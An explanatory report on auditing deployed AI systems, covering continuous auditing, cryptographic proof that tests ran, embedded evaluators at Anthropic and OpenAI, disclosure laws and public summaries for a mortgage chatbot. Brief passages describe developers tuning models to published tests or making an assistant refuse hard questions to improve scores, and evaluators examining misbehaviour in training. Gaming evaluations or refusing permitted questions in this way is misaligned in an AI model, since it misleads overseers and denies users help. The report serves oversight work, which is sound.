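Suppose a document update makes the assistant get an extra 1% of its answers wrong, or 100 a day. If this can happen at any time of year, the next annual audit is six months away on average, and by then customers will have received about 18,000 more wrong answers. A daily check might catch the fault after the first 100. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* says that audit documents often describe how a system worked months ago.

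In January 2026 the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008), a specification for more frequent checks. An organisation starts with the laws, standards and policies that its system has to meet. It identifies the relevant qualities and risks, turns them into measurable requirements, and chooses a metric for each. Software then takes the measurements repeatedly during development and use, stores the results and updates the system's conformity status. One of the specification's two worked examples is a support-ticket assistant that might leak personal data.

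If a weekly rebuild of the mortgage bank's document store raised the share of wrong answers above the limit, the assistant's status would change that day, and someone would have to decide whether to restore the old documents.

The method is continuous but not necessarily independent. ETSI provides separate paths for self-assessment, third-party assessment and certification, so a bank could run the whole process itself. Paul and Nandy also point out that TS 104 008 isn't a harmonised standard, so following it doesn't let a company presume that it complies with the AI Act. The specification also doesn't define which changes to a language model should trigger a new assessment. The Act requires one only after a "substantial modification". It is unclear whether a new prompt or a rebuilt index counts, so the bank has to write its own triggers.

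Daily measurements also keep missing whatever the people who chose them overlooked. During the two-week waiver, a daily run of the routing test would have produced a perfect score all fourteen times. A periodic auditor can ask why the test contains only pure Spanish. The bank needs both kinds of audit, and it should use the periodic one mainly to question the choice of daily measurements.

### Proof that a test took place

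An auditor can't rerun a test if the supplier refuses to hand over its model. Two techniques let the supplier prove what it ran while keeping the model secret.

The first uses a chip with a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that even the machine's administrator isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The chip calculates a hash of the program it loads and signs a statement, called an attestation, with a key protected by its hardware. The program can include the scores in the attestation, along with hashes of the model and questions. An auditor who has checked the program's code can then verify the signature and compare the hashes.

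This adds little computing time. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical language-model queries. At 7%, a 45-minute test suite would take about 48 minutes. The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the chip's key, which researchers have done with some designs.

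The second technique, a zero-knowledge proof, relies on cryptography instead of a trusted chip. The supplier publishes a commitment to its model, which works much like a hash, and then produces a proof that this model gave certain outputs for certain inputs. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the model. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang needed just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, and the proof took up less than 200 kilobytes. At that speed, proving the 1,500 answers in the bank's recommendation test would take more than fifteen days on the same equipment. Many commercial models are much larger, though newer methods and more machines could reduce the time. The auditor still has to trust the cryptography and the software that implements it.

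Neither technique shows that the questions were good or that customers use the model the supplier tested. A supplier could run twenty tests and submit only the attestation for the best result. The auditor can prevent this by choosing the questions after the supplier has committed to a model and by requiring proof of the first run.

### Why good evidence doesn't make an auditor independent

In 2026, the compliance firm Delve faced allegations that 493 of 494 security reports were nearly identical and that the conclusions existed before the evidence arrived. Delve denied the allegations.

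Similarity alone would be weak evidence of wrongdoing, since reports written against the same standard share a lot of wording. The evidence would be stronger if the reports also described the same samples and exceptions, because hundreds of companies are unlikely to all have the same faults, or all have none. The allegation about timing is more serious, because a conclusion written before the evidence arrives can't be based on that evidence, even if it turns out to be correct. Trusted timestamps on the auditor's drafts and the client's files would help settle such a dispute.

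Software that collects every log and matches it to the right control doesn't change who benefits when an audit passes. Suppose a vendor sells the mortgage bank evidence software, recommends an auditor and promises a certificate within weeks. The auditor depends on the vendor for new clients, and the vendor will lose customers if audits often fail. More accurate logs won't remove either incentive, and they may make a weak audit look more convincing.

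The bank can ask for evidence that the auditor exercises judgement. For example, the auditor should choose the samples and take them directly from the source systems, since a vendor's dashboard might leave out failures. The bank can also ask how many of the auditor's clients failed or had to fix something in the past year, because the certificate is worth less if none did.

### Outside evaluators inside AI laboratories

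Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a frontier model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind July's break-in at Hugging Face because it arose much earlier in development. Safety also depends on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, and an evaluator can't learn much about that by testing the model alone.

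In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Anthropic had begun by 15 October, giving six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators examine the information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions.

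METR's first reports under these terms show how much redactions can matter. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know what kind of evidence is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

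METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their terms are more limited than those METR has at Anthropic:

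| Evaluator | Team or duration | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Employee-like | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, and statements by employees need confirmation |
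| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected evaluations, past transcripts and safety case documents | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's rule that Apollo can publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring program was switched off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can disclose the refusal, but it needs other evidence to report that the program was off. A reliable audit trail could provide that evidence. OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

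The restriction on Transluce is harder to work around, since access to unreleased models is one of the main benefits of working inside a laboratory. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce commits to reporting which access requests OpenAI approved or declined. The full findings will go to the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

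METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes the pilots overall.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Talking to staff helps evaluators discover what they have missed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

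### Who pays, chooses and oversees

The simplest way to fund an evaluation is for the company to pay for it, as companies do for financial audits. This can start quickly and requires no new law, but an evaluator who expects another contract has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate its models from inside the company. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic has said that the money for evaluations should come from pooled or government funds, but neither exists yet.

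METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, but both receive computing resources and depend on the companies for access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) objects to this dependence, arguing that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and also objects that METR has too few staff and close personal ties to the industry. METR disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts laboratory staff. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw.

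A strict rule against such ties would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best. Requiring people to declare conflicts and to wait before moving between evaluator and company would exclude fewer, and OpenAI's protocols cover both. METR's disagreement over the warning threshold is some evidence that its staff will contradict a company they know well, though it doesn't answer the objection about authority.

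Who picks the evaluators matters as much as who pays them. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who works on site, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds, but a company could use the same power to keep out its most persistent critics. The OCC, a US bank regulator, gets most of its money from fees on the banks it supervises, but those banks don't choose their examiners. AI companies could similarly pay into a fund while a regulator or independent body assigned the evaluators.

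Evaluators need oversight too. Accreditation bodies check certifiers, but Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet govern what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI, in its principles for assessors, asks for time to fix problems before publication. That makes sense for a security flaw that others could exploit, but the delay needs a deadline, or a company could hold back an embarrassing report indefinitely.

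Even a well-funded and candid evaluator may have little influence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may not achieve much if their findings carry little weight in decisions about frontier development. By contrast, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank can't end the supervision just because it dislikes the order.

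## What different stakeholders need to be told

The auditor's finding about wrong repayment charges matters to many people who will never open the audit file. The approver has to decide whether the assistant can keep answering questions about charges. The four customers who got a wrong figure have to decide whether to ask for compensation. Branch staff will have to help the next borrower who arrives with a screenshot. Few of them would understand much of the full file, and the bank can't show it to customers because it includes other people's conversations.

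| Audience | Decision | Information that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Managers who approve releases | Release, hold or sign a waiver | Each result next to its threshold, unmet controls, reviewers' objections, the cost of waiting |
| Regulators | Investigate, order a change or take no action | The risk classification and its reasons, the evidence behind each claim, waivers, incidents, proof that nobody has altered the records |
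| Business customers, such as a broker that wants the assistant on its own website | Whether to buy it, and for which uses | Intended use, test conditions, failure rates, known gaps, notice of changes |
| People affected by an output | Rely on it, question it or complain | That a machine wrote it, what it drew on, how to reach a person, how to get an error corrected |
| Staff who use the system | When to trust it and when to step in | Typical errors with examples, current restrictions, who can switch it off |
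| The public, including journalists and researchers | Whether to use it or press for stricter rules | Results they can compare over time, serious incidents, who checked the claims |

The same fact may need different wording for each reader. In March, the approver needed the Spanish test score and the threshold it had missed. Branch staff needed to know that Spanish questions about repayment charges would come to them, and for how long.

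Regulators may need more explanation than the bank expects. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026), a paper on supervised trials of AI systems, notes that national authorities in some EU countries have little or no technical expertise in assessing AI. Outside experts interpret the results and compile the reports by hand.

Current transparency practices seem to serve ordinary users least well. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers. All three groups mainly wanted transparency to ensure accuracy and privacy. But only 28% of users said current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers.

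Users also reported wider gaps between the features they wanted and those they could find. These figures are less certain because the researchers left out answers from people who were unsure whether a feature existed, and those who answered "no" may have missed it. The researchers also recruited most of the policymakers through personal contacts.

### What the law requires

Much of the AI Act consists of duties to tell somebody something, but few of them bind the mortgage bank yet.

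| Rule | Who has to tell whom | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 11 | Providers of high-risk systems prepare technical documentation for the authorities, covering design, data, tests and risk management | Not yet in force |
| Article 13 | Providers give deployers instructions for use, including accuracy, known risks and human oversight | Not yet in force |
| Article 26 | Deployers tell workers about high-risk systems at work, and tell people when an Annex III system helps make decisions about them | Not yet in force |
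| Article 49 | Providers enter most Annex III systems in an EU database, much of which is public | No practical effect until the high-risk rules start |
| Article 50 | Providers make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system and mark generated content in machine-readable form; deployers label deepfakes | In force |
| Article 86 | Deployers explain an AI system's role in certain harmful decisions to the person affected | No practical effect until the high-risk rules start |
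| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Developers who sign it document their models for the AI Office and for companies that build on them | Voluntary, but the legal duties behind it are in force |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models publish safety information and report serious incidents to the state | In force since January 2026 |

The high-risk duties don't start until December 2027 at the earliest, but Article 50 already requires the bank's chat page to make clear that customers are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The duty to mark generated content covers text as well as images and sound. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems on the market before August had until 2 December to comply.

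If the bank started using the assistant to assess creditworthiness, a rejected borrower could use Article 86 to ask what role the assistant played and what the main elements of the decision were. The bank could answer properly only if it had saved the assistant's output and recorded what staff did with it, because telling the borrower that the system gave them a low score would not explain the decision.

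The EU code, published in July 2025, includes a standard documentation form that specifies which items go to the AI Office, to national authorities and to companies that build on the model. Developers of the most capable models also send the AI Office a report on each model's safety, and publish a summary if managing the risks requires it. The bank's supplier must therefore give the bank information that the public may never see.

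SB 53 relies more on publication. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. These duties don't apply to a bank that rents a model. The bank can read what its supplier has published, but it would find little there about mortgage questions.

A rule proposed in New York City would affect the assistant more directly if the bank served customers there. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that businesses would have to disclose automated customer service and let customers talk to a person. The systems would also have to avoid repeatedly giving irrelevant or incorrect answers, which would make the bank's failure rate a legal matter. According to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated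 customer service*, failing to tell consumers at the start that they aren't dealing with a person would count as a deceptive trade practice. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November.

### Generating a report from stored evidence

Staff don't have to write all of these documents by hand, because a program can assemble much of the content from the evidence records. For the mortgage assistant, it would:

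1. read the latest deployment record to find out which configuration customers are using;
2. fetch the evidence record for each required control and check its hash and expiry date;
3. calculate the failure rates and confidence intervals, and compare them with the last release;
4. put the results into a template for each audience;
5. print "not tested" wherever a record is missing.

Without the last step, a bank that skipped a test would get a shorter and more reassuring report.

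*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a working system that combines descriptions of benchmarks, records of public test results and facts about models. It displays them in one format for researchers and another for policy readers. Readers can trace each score to its source. For example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced questions in MATH-500, one version of that benchmark. The software also has to match names such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", which may refer to the same model.

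The researchers applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the published result lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. Software can point out such gaps, but it can't recover settings that nobody saved.

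A person still has to write the parts that no test produces. The product owner must describe what the assistant is for and what customers should do when it is wrong. Someone who knows the tests must list what they left out, and the approver must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. A language model could draft these passages, and *MetaGAI* (2026) offers a benchmark for software that writes such documentation. But a fluent paragraph about limitations is of little use if nobody has looked for them, so a named employee should approve the text.

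### A public summary for the mortgage assistant

After the September audit, the bank corrects the Spanish documents and adds mixed-language questions to its tests. Its next public summary might read:

| Item | Information for customers |
|---|---|
| Version | C14, in use since 9 November 2026 |
| Purpose | Explains mortgages and repayment charges. It doesn't recommend products or decide whether you can borrow |
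| Charges, English questions | 5 of 400 answers were wrong. The true rate is probably between 5 and 29 in 1,000 |
| Charges, Spanish questions | 6 of 400 answers were wrong. The true rate is probably between 7 and 32 in 1,000 |
| Charges, questions that mix both languages | 3 of 200 answers were wrong. The true rate is probably between 5 and 43 in 1,000 |
| Requests for a recommendation | The assistant wrongly recommended a product on 2 of 300 questions, each asked five times. The true rate is probably between 2 and 24 in 1,000 questions |
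| Ordinary mortgage questions | 3 of 100 answers were unhelpful. The true rate is probably between 10 and 85 in 1,000 |
| Real conversations | Advisers read 1,000 random answers from the previous version in October and found 12 wrong. The true rate is probably between 7 and 21 in 1,000 |
| Known gaps | The bank hasn't tested other languages and has few test questions from customers with several loans |
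| Changes since the last release | Corrected Spanish documents; new mixed-language test, added because four customers got a wrong charge in March; same model |
| Contact | Ask the mortgage team for a written quotation before you act on a figure. To question an answer, give them the reference number shown under the chat |

A page with only the words "tested for safety" gives a customer none of this. A reader couldn't tell which version the bank had tested, how many questions it had asked, or what had counted as a failure. The words would also have been true of the configuration that failed the Spanish test in March, because the bank had tested that one too, and they could be true of a worse assistant next year.

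The fuller summary is less comfortable for a bank to publish. At 10,000 questions a day, 12 wrong answers in 1,000 means about 120 a day, and a newspaper could print that figure. A competitor with a worse assistant might look safer if it published less detail. This is a good reason to require the same format from every bank.

Few customers will look for the summary before asking a question. A line directly under the answer advising customers to get a written quotation first would probably have done more to help the borrower who sold a house after reading the wrong charge.

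### Whose failures an average hides

An overall failure rate can hide a problem that affects one group. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 live answers were in English and 100 were in Spanish, with 6 wrong answers in each language. English speakers would get a wrong answer 0.7% of the time and Spanish speakers 6% of the time, but the overall rate would be 1.2%.

Eighteen civil rights, consumer and other civil society groups, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance, sent NIST the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). It calls for separate results for protected groups, for example by race, sex and disability. It also proposes stricter standards in fields such as housing, lending and employment, with documented human oversight and monitoring after release. The groups want NIST to recommend what to do when a test finds harm.

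The alliance had used the draft guidance to test whether language models that recommend houses to buyers steered them by race. Its staff checked the raw data by hand and found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. The letter doesn't give the number of errors, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often. The findings support the groups' request that evaluators in these fields also use human review, red-teaming and field tests.

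A bank may not know its customers' race or disability, and collecting this information creates a privacy risk. According to Orrick, the amended AI Act widens the legal basis for processing sensitive data to detect bias, though it doesn't require anyone to look for bias. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the organisation must protect the data.

### Whether readers understand the documents

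The best-known formats for AI documentation are the model card and the system card, which is supposed to describe the whole product. In a sample of 100 model cards from Hugging Face, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but more than 80% didn't cover interpretability, meaning how people can understand the way the model reaches its outputs.

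*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) found that most system cards also concentrate on the model and omit other parts of the system, such as access controls and logging. It recommends cards that record updates and corrected hazards from one release to the next. No supplier's card could have included a warning about a mistranslated sentence in the mortgage bank's own documents.

Even complete documentation can be hard to use. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that readers may have to piece together results from several documents and outdated links, then make sense of the technical terms. More detail can make this worse. *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026) cites a 2008 estimate that reading every privacy policy a person encounters in a year would take about 76 working days. Most people look for logos, ticks and colours instead, so a bank could win their trust with a badge that means very little.

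Some experimental evidence supports shorter documents. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared a one-page card with a full report on the same subjects. The participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the US public. Each person read a card about one supermarket system and a report about another, and after each wrote an email supporting or opposing the system. One system recognised shoppers' faces at the checkout, and the other read number plates in the car park.

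The emails averaged 3.33 out of 5 with the card and 2.12 with the report. Members of the public averaged 2.92 with the card and 1.91 with the report, and they finished about a minute sooner with the card. Compliance experts finished two and a half minutes sooner with it. Some participants in each group found the card too simple for a complex decision, and Bogucka and colleagues recommend using it alongside a full report.

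Two of the researchers graded the emails without knowing which document each writer had used. They gave credit for covering risks and mitigations, which the card sets out in a prominent section. The card may therefore have helped writers mention the right topics without helping them judge the system. The study didn't test whether readers could interpret a failure rate or whether they made better decisions.

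The bank's summary gives rates as "5 in 1,000" because people who are less comfortable with numbers understand frequencies better than percentages, according to research that Bogucka and colleagues review. The bank should still test the summary on a few dozen customers. It could ask them how many wrong answers they would expect in 1,000, and what they would do before paying off a loan.

### New York City's published bias audits

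Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to commission an independent bias audit every year if they use certain automated tools to choose candidates. They must also post a summary of the results online and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. American employers generally try to stay above 0.8, a rule of thumb in discrimination cases, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

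*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if, for example, it outweighs every other factor or overrules people's conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool does this, and two employers using identical software could have different duties.

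An investigator who finds no report can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law. The researchers call this "null compliance". It also makes the published results hard to interpret. Nearly all the posted audits had impact ratios above 0.8, either because the tools treated groups similarly or because employers with worse results kept them private. Publishing a bad ratio could invite a discrimination claim that would cost far more than the fine for not publishing.

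In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

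The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including staff training and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It also advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. It is too early to say whether more employers are complying.

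The AI Act's registration duty could create a similar problem. Providers will largely classify their own systems, so when a mortgage assistant is missing from the EU database, outsiders won't know whether it isn't high-risk or its provider misclassified it. A regulator could learn more by requiring companies to record why they consider a system exempt and checking a random sample of those records.

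### What model developers disclose

Developers of large AI models have also become less open since 2024, by one measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose their training data and how people use their models. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 but above the 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

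Part of the fall from 2024 reflects harder questions and a different set of companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) acknowledges that the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy. But some companies did disclose less. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Companies that wrote their own reports also scored higher, so the index partly measures how much effort companies put into reporting.

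Most companies published test results, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a bank choosing a model can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorised answers. The three companies that scored highest for disclosure sell mainly to businesses, perhaps because a business customer can refuse to sign a contract until its questions are answered.

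More of this information may now be going to governments and selected partners. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examined 13 organisations and describes progress in public reporting as uneven. It argues that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure, and that this can't produce the same trust and accountability as public reporting.

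### What to withhold, and from whom

Companies have legitimate reasons not to publish everything. The mortgage bank's prompt and supplier contract may be trade secrets, but its failure rates reveal little that a competitor could copy. In a February 2025 case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that when a company claims that explaining an automated decision would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the secret against the affected person's right to know.

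SB 53 allows developers to redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. The mortgage bank could do the same. Readers would then know that a result on attacks had been removed, and a regulator could later check whether the reason was sound.

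Privacy rarely justifies withholding totals, though it is a good reason to withhold conversations. Results for very small groups are an exception, since a figure for the three customers who used the assistant in one village could identify them. The bank can combine such groups in the figures it publishes and give the regulator the separate results.

Security is a good reason to keep back the prompts that worked in attacks, but the bank can still publish how often attacks succeeded.

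Developers may tune the assistant to published tests, so the bank should publish only the scoring rules and a few example questions. Its summary reports unhelpful answers as well as wrong ones, so that developers can't improve the published figures by making the assistant refuse difficult questions.

Plain summaries reduce information overload but leave out evidence that experts need. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) proposes a label modelled on food labels, with links to the underlying measurements, transcripts and reliability checks. For the mortgage assistant, customers could read the summary, brokers could get the test conditions, and regulators could see the full records, though access to transcripts would be restricted.

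Such tiered access works only if the people with the most access use it. New York's enforcement agency had the published audits and still missed most of the potential problems. The bank can help by printing a hash of the full report on the public summary. A regulator who asks for the report two years later still has to read it, but can use the hash to confirm that the report hasn't changed since the bank published the summary.
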